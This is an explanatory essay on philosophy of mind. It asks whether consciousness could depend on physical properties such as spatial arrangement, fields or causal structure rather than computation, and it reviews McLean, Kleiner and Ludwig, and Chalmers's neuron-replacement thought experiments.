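# Can consciousness be real and physical without being a computation? Spatial arrangement and other candidate properties

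## Consciousness as real and physical but not a computation

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of chocolate or the feeling of a scraped knee. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that there is "something it is like" to be a creature that has it. Human beings have it because of something about their brains, but philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what that something is. One popular answer, *computational functionalism*, is that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. A brain takes in information, transforms it and produces behaviour, and on this view anything that carried out the same transformations would have the same experience, whether it used neurons, silicon or water pipes. Many statements of the view add that the computation is also necessary.

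Some people reject computational functionalism because they believe in immaterial souls, and others because they think there is no such thing as experience in the relevant sense. But someone can also reject it while holding that experience is real and physical. They then have to say which physical property matters besides the computation. Proposals include the spatial arrangement of neurons, the causal structure of the brain, its electromagnetic field and the chemistry of living cells. Each of these is a *candidate property*, meaning a physical property that someone proposes is necessary for consciousness in addition to the computation.

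### Roles, realizers and what physicalism requires

*Functionalism*, without the adjective, is a wider view: a mental state's causal role (what causes it and what it causes) makes it the state it is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) explains the idea with a heart. Something is a heart because it pumps blood, so a titanium pump that does the job counts as much as a muscle does. Pumping is the role, and the muscle or titanium pump is the *realizer*, the physical mechanism that fills the role in a particular body. For a functionalist, pain is likewise whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, avoidance and the wish for it to stop.

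A heart does more than pump blood. It also warms the chest and makes a thump that a doctor can hear. A neuron passes on signals, but it also burns sugar, gives off heat and produces a weak electric field. All of these effects are part of the neuron's *causal role*. Its *computational role* includes only the effects that appear in an abstract description of how the brain processes information. How many appear depends on the *grain* of the description, which can range from whole-brain behaviour down to molecules. So a functionalist need not be a computational functionalist. For example, Chandaria and colleagues describe someone who thinks that pain has to act on hormones and on the body's regulation of itself, which is a causal role that involves more than data processing. They attribute much confusion in the literature to conflating the two views.

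*Realism about consciousness* is the view that there is an objective fact about whether a system has experience and what that experience is. Illusionists disagree. Keith Frankish, for example, accepts that people perceive things, get hurt and talk about it, but denies that there is a further private, ineffable quality. On his view, the brain gives itself the impression of one. (David Chalmers has replied that there is already something it is like to be under the impression of pain.) An illusionist therefore has little use for a candidate property such as the position of a system's neurons. Once someone has explained why the system reacts and reports as it does, including why it insists that it has experiences, the illusionist sees nothing left for that property to explain. A realist thinks the experience itself still needs an explanation.

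*Physicalism* is the view that the physical facts fix everything about consciousness. Frank Jackson asks us to imagine a copy of the world that matches the original in every physical respect and contains nothing extra. If physicalism is true, the copy contains all the same experiences.

A physicalist need not be a computational functionalist. Let P be everything physical about a system over some period, C(P) the computation it performs, and E its experience. The physicalist claims that P fixes E. The computational functionalist claims that C(P) already fixes E, which is a much stronger claim because many different physical systems perform the same computation. To deny the stronger claim and keep the weaker one, a physicalist needs only one possible pair of systems with C(P₁) = C(P₂) and E₁ ≠ E₂. Physicalism then requires P₁ and P₂ to differ in some physical respect other than the computation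 they perform.

A comment on Euan McLean's LessWrong post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* (2024) gives a deliberately unrealistic example. Suppose someone believed that all ball-and-disk integrators were conscious. These are old mechanical calculators in which a ball rolling on a spinning disk adds up a quantity. A digital computer can calculate the same integral by very different physical steps, and the believer could coherently say that the computer feels nothing, without appealing to anything supernatural.

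### McLean's statement of the position

McLean makes three assumptions. The first is that consciousness is real. The second is that a correct theory exists which maps a physical system's third-person properties, the ones an outside observer could measure, to whether it has experience and what the experience is like. He calls this assumption materialism, though it is weaker than physicalism, because a dualist who believed in strict laws linking matter to experience could also accept it. The third is that phenomenal consciousness is one component of the mind, so computation might explain memory or attention without explaining experience.

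McLean argues against a demanding version of computational functionalism, on which running the right program is necessary and sufficient for consciousness and also determines every aspect of the experience. He reports that his confidence in this version fell from about 80% to about 30%. It would be false if two machines ran the same program but saw slightly different reds. A modest version, on which the program determines only whether there is any experience at all, might still be true. McLean concedes that his arguments have much less force against modest versions.

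He has two main arguments. The more abstract one is that what a system computes depends on how somebody describes it, whereas what it experiences does not. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the claim about computation with a device that puts out 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts is read as "1", the device computes AND, but if 0 volts is read as "1", it computes OR. Nobody thinks that relabelling the voltages could start or stop a headache. This is a real difficulty for computational functionalism, but probably not a refutation. The device responds in the same pattern whichever labels people use, and a computational functionalist can tie experience to that pattern. Philosophers such as Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini have offered causal or mechanistic criteria for doing roughly that.

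The more empirical argument is that the brain has no clean software layer. In a computer chip, the charges in the transistors and the inputs are enough to predict what the program will do, whatever paths individual charges take. McLean doubts the brain has such a layer between behaviour and biophysics, because details as small as mitochondria and the routes of neurotransmitters affect when neurons fire. Commenters objected that an algorithm can be noisy. A Monte Carlo program, which uses random numbers to estimate a quantity, might return 7.98 on one run and 8.01 on the next when the right answer is 8, but it runs the same algorithm both times.

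McLean agreed about noise and narrowed his claim with an example. Suppose temperatures in the brain fluctuate between 38 and 39°C. If a simulation of the brain works with the temperature set to 38.5°C throughout, or with random values in that range, then the abstract description can leave temperature out. Temperature is a problem for that description only if the simulation fails until it reproduces the actual pattern of heat flow in detail. Even then, a computational functionalist could adopt a finer grain and count the heat flow as part of the computation. So this argument weakens the view that a fairly simple program is enough for consciousness, but leaves computational functionalism at a fine enough grain largely unaffected.

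McLean does not propose a property to replace computation. A commenter suggested that the location of neurons might be that property.

### Two meanings of "functional"

The discussion under the post also separated two questions people may be asking when they ask whether consciousness is functional. The first is about causes: does having an experience affect what the brain does next? If not, consciousness is epiphenomenal, meaning that the brain produces experience but experience has no effect on the brain. The second is about level: does consciousness belong to an abstract description of the brain's workings or to the underlying physical detail? A commenter used "functional" for the question about causes and reserved "functionalism" for an answer to the question about level, and pointed out that a realist can accept that consciousness is functional without being a functionalist.

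Take someone who thinks that experience resides in the brain's electric field, and that the field pushes neurons towards or away from firing. For this person experience is thoroughly active. It still does not belong to the program, because another machine could produce the same pattern of firing with no such field. (Whether a physicalist can go further and let the property do nothing at all in the brain's processing is doubtful. The same discussion contains an argument that it must do computational work.)

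### Wrong material, wrong places, wrong causal structure

Suppose that a machine performs the right computation and yet has no experience. What could have gone wrong?

A computer might lack consciousness because it is made of the wrong material. Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" is that experience may depend on the mechanisms that fill functional roles in animals, such as transmitter molecules crossing a synapse and ions passing through channels, and not just on the roles. Block allows that different ions might also work. Biological naturalists, who think that only living systems are conscious, also hold that not every material will do.

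Alternatively, its parts may be in the wrong places. *Spatial arrangement* means the distances, directions and contacts between the parts of a brain. A wiring diagram shows only which parts signal to which, so two brains could share one diagram even if every connection in the second were a kilometre long. The commenter who suggested that location matters cited the synchronised firing of neurons and *ephaptic coupling*, in which one neuron influences another through the electric field in the surrounding tissue, without a synapse.

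Another candidate property is causal structure, the pattern in which the parts of a system act on one another. Supporters of integrated information theory measure consciousness with a quantity, Φ, that depends on how strongly a system's parts constrain each other as a whole. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from that literature with three networks, each made of three on-off units. Each network counts eight input pulses and then emits an output. All three go through the same cycle of overall states, but their internal connections differ, and Φ is high for one network, lower for another and zero for the third taken as a whole. If Φ measures consciousness, the networks' shared function does not determine how conscious they are.

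A thought experiment can separate material from spatial arrangement, which are easy to confuse. Surgeons replace every neuron in a patient's head with a silicon chip. Each chip sits exactly where its neuron sat, and receives and sends the same signals at the same moments. For a second patient, engineers leave the skull empty and run the same program on a server in another country, connected by radio to the body's nerves (assuming no delay). Both patients can still walk and talk.

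Both systems are made of silicon and perform the same computation. A computational functionalist therefore has to say that both are conscious if the original brains were. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living material has to say that neither is conscious. Someone who thinks that spatial arrangement matters can say that the patient with the chips is conscious and the patient with the server is not.

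*Substrate independence*, the claim that consciousness does not depend on a particular material, is therefore different from computational functionalism, although people often use the two names interchangeably. If the right computation is sufficient for consciousness and silicon can perform it, then neurons are not required. But showing that neurons are not required would not show that the right computation is sufficient. Even conclusive evidence that the patient with the chips was conscious would not settle whether the patient with the server was.

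The server differs from the chips in more than location. A conventional server runs the program by moving numbers between memory and processors, so its parts do not act on one another in the way that neurons do. A supporter of integrated information theory could therefore judge the two patients' consciousness differently without treating distance as relevant. To isolate the effect of spatial arrangement, the engineers would have to take the chips out of the skull and scatter them while keeping every connection and delay the same.

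| System | Living material | Parts in their original places | Brain's causal structure, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | yes | yes | yes |
| Chips where the neurons were | no | yes | yes |
| Chips scattered, connections and delays preserved | no | no | yes |
| Same program on a conventional server | no | no | no |

### Where the position sits among other views

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by level and by force. The levels, which follow the neuroscientist David Marr, are the mapping from inputs to outputs, the algorithm, and the physical build of the system. An objection with degree 1 force counts against computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible. If a degree 2 objection is correct, digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and if a degree 3 objection is correct, digital consciousness is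 impossible.

Spatial arrangement does not have its own entry among the 14. By Campero and colleagues' definitions, it would go on the physical level with a force of degree 1, since the patient with digital chips in the right places would satisfy it. They explicitly allow for this view. A person can reject computational functionalism and still accept conscious digital systems, so long as the hardware meets conditions that "do not quite count as 'computational'". They class integrated information theory as a degree 3 objection on the physical level, because everything a conventional computer does passes through components such as a serial processor, which keeps Φ low at every level of description. Under analog processing, they also mention the location of synapses as one of the physical quantities that brains may compute with. But if location matters only because the brain computes with it,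 a computational functionalist can include it in the computation and keep their view.

Robert Long, in *Three axes of consciousness*, offers a simpler way to classify theories of consciousness. The blogger Scott Alexander had divided them into physical, supernatural and computational theories. Long objects that computations happen in physical things, so a theory can be both physical and computational. He instead proposes three independent questions: whether everything is fundamentally material, whether lawlike regularities connect states of matter with states of consciousness, and at what level of description those regularities hold. Chalmers, a property dualist, answers no to the first question but is sympathetic to machine consciousness. By contrast, a physicalist who rejects computational functionalism thinks that everything is material and that the regularities exist, but that they hold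 at some level of physical detail that the computation leaves out.

Long describes the question about level as a contest between biology and computation, which leaves out other possibilities. A reader objected that consciousness might depend on particular configurations of energy or fields, which need be neither biological nor computational. Bradford Saad, in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, makes a similar complaint about Seth, a neuroscientist and biological naturalist. Saad lists several views that are neither functionalist nor biological, including some versions of the identity theory, which holds that an experience is identical to a physical state. Spatial arrangement is not a computation either, and it need not be biological, because chips in a skull could be arranged in the right way without being alive.

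How many philosophers hold such a position is hard to say, because the best-known survey did not offer it as an answer. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The answers on offer for consciousness, according to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, were functionalism, eliminativism, dualism, panpsychism and identity theory. Functionalism drew 33%, dualism 22% and identity theory 13%, by the figures in *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blogger's summary of the results. Computational functionalism was not an option, and since it is the narrower view, Saad infers that at most a third of philosophers accept it and perhaps far fewer. (He guesses that it is more popular among neuroscientists.)

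On a separate question, 52% of the philosophers were physicalists about the mind. If much the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of the philosophers were physicalists who did not choose functionalism. Some of them were eliminativists and some were presumably undecided, so this figure doesn't measure support for the position, but it does suggest that physicalism without functionalism is not unusual.

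## The argument that the property must do work in the brain

A physicalist who rejects computational functionalism needs some way to choose among many physical properties. In the discussion under *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, the commenter who suggested the location of neurons also suggested that any candidate property "probably has to play a significant computational role in the brain". Without such a role, the commenter wrote, contradictions arise when we compare the brain with its *twin*, a system that lacks the property but is otherwise as similar as possible.

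The comment makes this argument in one sentence, without specifying the contradictions. A reader can reconstruct them only by adding two unstated premises: that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour, and that what people say about their experience depends on that experience.

### The twin that lacks an idle property

The candidate property, X, is *idle* if removing it would not change the brain's processing or behaviour. The argument is as follows.

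1. There is a fact about whether a system has experience.
2. Nothing has experience without X.
3. Physical causes suffice for everything a brain does, including the mouth movements that produce the words "I am conscious".
4. People's reports respond to their experience. They say that they are conscious at least partly because they are.
5. Suppose that X is idle.
6. Then a person could have a twin that lacks X, fires the same spikes and says "I am conscious" (from 3 and 5).
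7. The person is conscious and the twin is not, so the person's report is true and the twin's is false (from 1 and 2).
8. Both reports have the same causes, so the person would have said the same thing without any experience (from 5, 6 and 7).
9. This contradicts 4. So X is not idle.

Suppose someone proposed that consciousness requires carbon-12, and that replacing it with the heavier carbon-13 would leave the firing of every neuron unchanged. (This is a simplification, because real isotopes react at slightly different speeds.) Maria burns her tongue on her coffee. Receptors fire, signals reach her cortex, and she puts down the cup and says "that hurt". Her carbon-13 twin drinks the same coffee, has the same neural activity and says the same words. According to the proposal, Maria is in pain and her twin feels nothing. Yet if asked how they knew that it hurt, both would give the same answer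 with the same conviction. A neuroscientist could trace the causes of Maria's words from the burn to the muscles of her tongue without mentioning the weight of her carbon. If the proposal were true, Maria would be right that it hurt, but only by luck, because she would have said the same thing if she had felt nothing.

This is strange, but it is a contradiction only if we assume that reports respond to experience. Harth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about a thought experiment in which consciousness fades while behaviour stays the same. Harth asks whether two systems could behave the same way, B(S₁) = B(S₂), while one has almost no consciousness and the other has some, C(S₁) ≈ 0 ≠ C(S₂). Harth thinks such a mismatch would probably not be all that odd for a realist without additional assumptions.

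The premise about physical causes is less controversial. It rules out the objection that the twin, lacking experience, would fall silent. Even some dualists accept the premise. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, does not dispute that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical effect has sufficient physical causes.

A property that has no effect on Maria's reports does not gain one by being part of her pain. A physicalist might say that her pain is a compound of certain spikes and carbon-12, so her pain causes her report because the spikes do. But the carbon-12, which makes the difference between pain and no pain, would still contribute nothing to her saying that she is in pain. Similarly, when a red car dents a wall, something red has dented the wall, but the paint had nothing to do with it.

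The argument so far shows only that X does something, which is less than the "significant computational role" in the comment. Oxygen, for example, does something, because a brain soon stops working without it. But a person's oxygen supply is much the same whether she is looking at a red wall or a green one, so it can't be what her report of red responds to. If X only switches experience on or off, a crude effect like oxygen's might be enough to satisfy the argument. If X also determines whether she sees red or green, then differences in X have to reach the parts of her brain that control speech in enough detail for her to give the right answer, which is close to saying that X carries information.

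### Why reports should respond to experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defended something like the fourth premise in his posts against philosophical zombies. A zombie is an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person but has no experience. It writes the same books about the mystery of consciousness as the person does, and for the same physical reasons. Yudkowsky argued that if experience plays no part in producing those books, it is an extraordinary coincidence that the person's books are about something real. He concluded that consciousness must be one of the causes of people's talk about it.

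Physicalists reject zombies, but Maria's twin is not a zombie, because it differs from her physically. Still, a physicalist who thinks carbon-12 is necessary for consciousness but idle faces the same coincidence as the people Yudkowsky was criticising. In both cases, what makes reports of consciousness true plays no part in producing them.

A similar requirement follows from what Chalmers (2018) calls the *meta-problem of consciousness*, the problem of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is so hard to explain. Saying this is behaviour, so it should have an explanation in terms of brain mechanisms, which realists and illusionists can both look for. Anyone who claims that X is the basis of experience must then explain how X relates to people's insistence that they have experience. If X has no causal role, the full explanation of that insistence leaves X out.

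At that point we can make a debunking argument, in which we trace a belief to causes unconnected with its truth and conclude that we should trust the belief less. A commenter on the essay *Abandoning functionalism* suggests that debunking arguments can support functionalism. The commenter means functionalism about causal roles, such as effects on attention, beliefs and what people say, rather than about abstract mathematical functions. So even if the debunking argument succeeds, it supports functionalism in the wide sense, and computational functionalism requires a further step.

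Researchers who study consciousness also rely on the premise in practice. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) describes a typical example of such research. Researchers show a volunteer an image followed by a mask, and she presses a button to indicate whether she consciously saw the image. Electrodes record her brain activity, and the researchers compare the trials on which she saw the image with those on which she did not. If neither the button press nor the recording depends on what she experienced, the comparison cannot support any theory of consciousness. Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness *dynamically relevant* if a system's physical states evolve differently with it than without it. They argue that the science of consciousness makes no sense unless consciousness is dynamically relevant, but admit that this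 doesn't prove it is.

This argument may overstate how much the science needs. A barometer helps predict storms even though storms do not move its needle, because low pressure causes both the storm and the needle's movement. Button presses could be evidence of experience in the same way if one brain state caused both the press and the experience. But researchers would need some reason to believe in that common cause, and it is hard to see where they could get one if every report would have been the same without the experience.

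Kleiner and Ludwig also complain that the mathematics of integrated information theory doesn't make consciousness dynamically relevant. The theory's algorithm takes a physical description of a system and returns a description of its experience without changing how the system physically evolves, so they think the mathematics needs revision. This complaint seems too quick if experience is itself physical. A formula that calculates the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules doesn't change that motion either, but we don't conclude that temperature has no effects.

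### The epiphenomenalist's reply

Epiphenomenalists, who deny that experience affects the brain, can accept everything about Maria and her twin except the premise that her pain affects her report.

In "The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment", a chapter of his 1996 book, Chalmers discusses the difficulties this raises. He also asks whether his own view is a form of epiphenomenalism. The objections he considers include arguments from self-knowledge, memory and reference. Roughly, if experience does not affect our judgments, it is hard to see how we can know about it, remember it or refer to it. He argues that these problems pose "no fatal difficulties" for his view.

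An epiphenomenalist can reply that our evidence for our own pain is the pain itself, whereas we learn about the weather through a chain of causes that ends in a belief. Maria's twin has no pain and therefore lacks that evidence, so the two are not equally justified even though they say the same words. This may explain how Maria knows she is in pain, but her evidence still has nothing to do with why she says "that hurt", or why she would defend the claim in an argument. And for a physicalist, the extra evidence would have to be something physical, in this case the weight of her carbon atoms.

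Epiphenomenalists can also appeal to a common cause, as with the barometer. Suppose that, by a law of nature, the brain state that makes Maria say "that hurt" also causes her pain. Then her report is reliable, because the state never occurs without the pain. Chalmers is well placed to give this reply, because he argues that every system with the right functional organisation has the same sort of experience, whatever it is made of. On his view, a twin that shared Maria's functional organisation would share her pain.

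Someone who believes in an idle X can't say the same, because the twin has the brain state without X. They can say at most that reports are reliable among ordinary humans, who all happen to have X. That removes some of the luck, since Maria is not just guessing each time, but it doesn't explain why the brains that make such reports have X.

In the nineteenth century, William James raised a related problem about evolution. Burning hurts, and eating when hungry is pleasant. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain why they match what is good or bad for the animal, because animals that enjoyed burning themselves would have left fewer offspring. But if feelings do nothing, selection cannot shape them, and burning could just as well have felt pleasant, as long as the animal still pulled away.

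Frank Jackson, who defended epiphenomenalism in the 1980s, answered that selection can also favour by-products. The weight of a polar bear's coat does not help the bear, but a warm coat is a heavy one. Similarly, selection for the brain state that makes an animal pull away might bring pain with it. This is a good explanation of how a useless feeling could exist. But it doesn't explain why the feeling is unpleasant unless the laws of nature happen to pair harmful things with unpleasant feelings, and that pairing is what James wanted explained.

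So epiphenomenalism is coherent, and the twin argument does not refute it. But people usually accept it because they think that experience is not physical and that physical causes leave no effects for it to produce. A physicalist doesn't have this motive, because a physical property can easily be among the physical causes of speech. It would be odd to accept all the problems of epiphenomenalism just to keep a physical property that has no effects.

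### What remains without the computation?

Another commenter under McLean's post challenged the candidate properties with a thought experiment. Suppose that *Homo sapiens* is conscious and *Homo erectus* was not, so some structure in our brains must make the difference. We could list every statement that distinguishes this structure from anything in an *erectus* brain, then cross out every statement equivalent to saying that the structure performs a certain computation. The commenter expected the remaining statements to describe something like lipid bubbles that pump sodium ions in a certain geometric configuration, and saw no reason why that should matter to consciousness.

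The commenter also argued that the relevant property has to be fairly simple. If consciousness appeared only with *Homo sapiens*, a small number of changes to the brain must account for it. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, cannot be the difference, because *Homo erectus* had it too. If instead every animal with a nervous system is conscious, hydras and humans must share the property. Nervous systems are so varied that anything they all share should have a short description. If consciousness arose somewhere between these extremes, a limited set of biological changes must still separate conscious animals from their unconscious ancestors.

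This objection seems right against anyone who thinks consciousness depends on an endless list of biophysical details. It is less of a problem for someone who proposes a single property, such as a certain kind of electric field, which could have a short description and occur in many species.

The question about what is left is harder to assess. Geometry, chemistry and fields all remain after the crossing-out, but the commenter objects that none of them looks like something that could produce experience. But it is also hard to see why performing a computation should feel like anything. The challenge is best taken as a demand that everyone, including computational functionalists, explain why their candidate property matters.

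### If the property does work

If a candidate property affects the brain, researchers can detect it. Removing or altering it should change how neurons fire or how the person behaves, and if careful experiments find no such change, that counts against the candidate. The location of neurons could meet this requirement, since it might affect processing through ephaptic coupling. A positive result would not be enough to show that a property explains consciousness, because the brain depends on many things that probably have little to do with experience in particular.

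Evolution could also select for such a property. If X helped a brain process information faster or with less energy, animals with X would have had an advantage, and James's problem would be much easier to solve.

Engineers might then want X for the same reasons. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean suggests that even if consciousness is not itself a function, it probably serves one in biology, such as modelling the environment energy-efficiently. If that function is useful for future AI, he argues, engineers will build in whatever property creates consciousness. He quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that a thing's function limits what it can be made of: "Swiss cheese would make for a terrible bicycle chain, let alone a mind."

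A commenter called this a decent argument that AI consciousness will happen, and added that the weaker claim, that it is possible, needs much less support. A physicalist who denies the weaker claim would have to say that consciousness depends on a physical property that no artificial system could have. The commenter found this highly suspect.

McLean's prediction has a gap, however, because engineers want the result and usually don't mind how they get it. A glass lens can produce the Fourier transform of an image (its breakdown into spatial frequencies) in the time light takes to cross the apparatus, but engineers often do the calculation on a digital chip. X might be how the brain does something useful and still never appear in a machine that does the same thing.

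### Kleiner and Ludwig's argument about chips

Kleiner and Ludwig also start from the idea that consciousness makes a difference to what a system does, but conclude that AI systems running on present-day processors are not conscious. Their argument is based on how chips are made. Before production, engineers use simulation and formal proof to check that a chip's design meets its computational specification. After production, they test that the physical chip meets it too. The design and error correction prevent or suppress deviations. If consciousness made a chip behave differently, that would be a deviation from the specification, and verification would have excluded it.

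Let k_comp be the sequence of states that the specification prescribes, and let k* be the sequence that actually occurs, described at the same level. Verification ensures that k* = k_comp. If consciousness is dynamically relevant at this level, a conscious chip would have k* ≠ k_comp, so a verified chip is not conscious.

But consciousness might act at a lower level, for example by moving electrons in ways that never change a bit. To cover this case, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that facts at the computational level or above settle whether an AI system is conscious. If a chip is conscious while it runs some program, it must then also be conscious in the sequence of events that quantum theory alone predicts, because the chip runs the same program in that sequence. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, conscious systems depart from what quantum theory alone predicts, so the chip cannot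 be conscious.

They grant that verification is imperfect, but reply that the errors it misses are mostly random, whereas they would expect consciousness to have systematic effects. They also say their result doesn't imply that deterministic systems can't be conscious, because the obstacle is that the design forces a chip to follow a formal scheme that takes no account of consciousness. A verified probabilistic chip would let consciousness influence which outcome occurs, but not change the probabilities. They are less sure that their argument applies to quantum computers, since consciousness might have something to do with measurement.

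The theorem assumes that computational facts settle whether an AI system is conscious. A physicalist who rejects computational functionalism has no reason to grant this, so the theorem is less of a threat to them than it looks. If the field around a chip matters to consciousness, two chips could run the same program and differ in experience.

The proof also requires that anything which makes a system depart from a higher-level theory makes it depart from fundamental physics too. Kleiner and Ludwig's example of a resistor seems to be a counterexample. Circuit theory does not mention temperature, but warming a resistor changes its resistance and therefore the voltage in the circuit, so they count temperature as dynamically relevant. The warm resistor still obeys quantum theory, and it departs from the simple circuit description only because that description leaves temperature out. Similarly,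 a physicalist can say that a coarse description of the brain leaves out consciousness and a complete physical description includes it. The theorem is more of a problem for people who think consciousness makes the brain depart from what fundamental physics predicts.

### The work and the thing that does it

The twin argument and the question about what remains seem to rule out any candidate property as an alternative to computation. The property is idle if it does no computational work, and if it does some, a computational functionalist can include that work in the computation and say that the work is what matters.

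But we can describe the work without mentioning what does it. "This part passes on a signal when it receives two others" could describe a neuron, a transistor or a valve. X could do that work in a human brain, and experience could depend on X itself.

The argument about Maria's twin can't exclude the possibility that X affects the brain. That twin had nothing in place of X, and it behaved like Maria only because X had no effects. If X does affect the brain, removing it changes the twin's spikes and perhaps its reports. To keep the reports the same, the twin would need a substitute that produced the same effects as X by other means, as in the thought experiments that replace neurons with artificial parts. This twin would also say "I am conscious", and a defender of X would have to call that false. But X would help to cause Maria's report and not the twin's, so Maria's being conscious could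 still be the reason she says she is.

A commenter under McLean's post quoted an analogy of Ned Block's that makes the same point. Two computers perform the same computation, one with electricity and the other with fluid. The hydraulic computer needs its fluid to compute, but this gives us no reason to think the electronic one contains fluid. Nor does the electronic computer's success without fluid show that the fluid makes no difference in the hydraulic one. If experience is like the fluid, a machine could do everything a brain does and feel nothing, but if experience is like the computation, that machine would have it too.

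## Thought experiments that replace neurons with artificial parts

If the candidate property X affects the brain, a twin of Maria who lacks X and still says "that hurt" needs something else to produce X's effects. Philosophers usually imagine a silicon chip that does the work of a neuron. In principle, surgeons could turn Maria into such a twin by replacing her neurons one at a time. If the twin feels nothing, Maria must lose her experience during the surgery, and it is hard to say how that could happen without her or anyone else noticing.

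Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses this difficulty to defend the principle of organizational invariance: any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience. To specify a functional organization, we list a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which these states depend on earlier states and inputs and produce outputs. We leave out what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to settle how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks that a description neuron by neuron is probably enough. He calls two systems *functional isomorphs* if they share such an organization and are in corresponding states. (Without the condition about states, a person's sleeping twin would count.)

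The principle is about the laws of nature. Chalmers grants that we can imagine an isomorph without experience, just as we can imagine a world without relativity, but he argues that no such isomorph exists in our world.

### Fading qualia

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers first assumes what he wants to refute, that he could have a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no qualia. Surgeons then replace his neurons with chips, one by one. Each chip takes in the same electrical signals and ions as the neuron it replaced, computes a response, and puts out what the neuron would have. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, the surgeons connect their chips directly. At the end only chips remain, and Chalmers has become a copy of Robot. His functional organization and behaviour have stayed the same throughout.

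Since he had experience at the start and has none at the end, it must either vanish at a single step or fade over many. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron, or perhaps a few molecules inside it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because the known fundamental laws contain no such jumps.

If consciousness fades as neurons are replaced, there is someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says his head is throbbing, but he experiences only a tepid pink, a distant rumble and a very mild twinge. Joe is conscious and reasons perfectly well, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

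Chalmers's argument depends on the premise that a conscious, rational being whose mind is working properly can form roughly accurate judgments about its own experience. He offers this as a generalisation from the cases we know. If it holds for Joe, then Joe's experience has not faded, and Robot is conscious.

Some people are badly wrong about their experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that something has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning. He also considers ordinary fading, such as falling asleep. Sleepy people have less experience, but they also function differently and don't usually insist that they are wide awake.

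In John Searle's version of the surgery, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." He knows what is happening but cannot say it, so he isn't mistaken about his experience. Chalmers objects that there is nowhere in the brain for this knowledge to be. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and it would be odd if the chips produced his horror. This objection seems right. A physicalist could insist that the same pattern of activity is the thought "pretty colours" in neurons and the thought "I'm going blind" in silicon, but then what people believe would depend very little on how their brains work.

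### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The fading argument doesn't rule this out, because people in the middle of the series could have experiences between red and blue and still be right about which colours look different from each other.

To deal with this possibility, Chalmers considers what happens when 10%, 20% and so on, up to 90%, of the brain is silicon. Red and blue are too different to be connected by ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference, though it replaces no more than a tenth of the system. Chalmers imagines himself on one side of that step and Bill on the other, and supposes for simplicity that he sees red and Bill sees blue. Their brains differ only in one circuit, which is made of neurons in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

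Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Chalmers looks at an apple and sees red. When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over from the neural one, so he is physically like Bill in every relevant way and must see blue. Each further flip changes the colour he sees. But his functional organization stays the same as it would have been without the flips. He doesn't react or remark on the change, and on any account that ties judgments to how the brain functions, he doesn't judge that anything has changed.

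This time the premise is that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in experience. This premise is harder to reject than the one about Joe, because Joe is wrong about a steady state that he might never have compared with anything else. Someone who rejects the new premise has to accept that a careful observer's experience of the apple could switch back and forth between red and blue without the observer noticing.

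The argument has some gaps. It allows differences too small to notice, such as a slightly darker red. It doesn't cover isomorphs that run at a different speed, because a fast circuit can't simply take over from a slow one. It also leaves open whether experience at the unattended edge of vision could change. Chalmers keeps the replaced part small because, if it were half the brain, an opponent could say the switch creates a new person who has nothing to compare. He thinks none of these gaps leads to an attractive position, and he is probably right about most of them, since it would be strange if silicon could invert only the colours a person wasn't attending to.

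Chalmers also raises a worry about ordinary brains, whose molecules change from moment to moment. He mentions position and atomic makeup among the properties that can change while function stays the same. If such details determined experience, our qualia might be changing all the time. This is a serious objection to the view that the spatial arrangement of neurons matters, but small movements might make differences too slight to notice, or only the large-scale arrangement might count. The replacement arguments count against this view only if the surgeons also move the parts, because putting each chip where its neuron sat leaves the arrangement unchanged.

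### Should anyone believe the half-replaced patient?

A sceptic about machine consciousness distrusts Robot when it says that it sees bright red, because the sceptic thinks Robot's processing would produce those words with or without experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that the sceptic then has no reason to trust Joe either, because Joe's words come from the same organization. Chalmers would reply that Joe is at least conscious, while there is nobody inside Robot to be mistaken. But a small amount of experience doesn't obviously make a report more accurate. And even if introspection is reliable in ordinary people, it might not be reliable in people who have had parts of their brains replaced.

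Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, raises a similar objection to the dancing argument. He sees nothing absurd in supposing that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input from the back before and after the switch. A commenter who sided with Chalmers replied that the argument only needs the unnoticed change to be very implausible in our world, and that Chalmers never claimed it was a contradiction.

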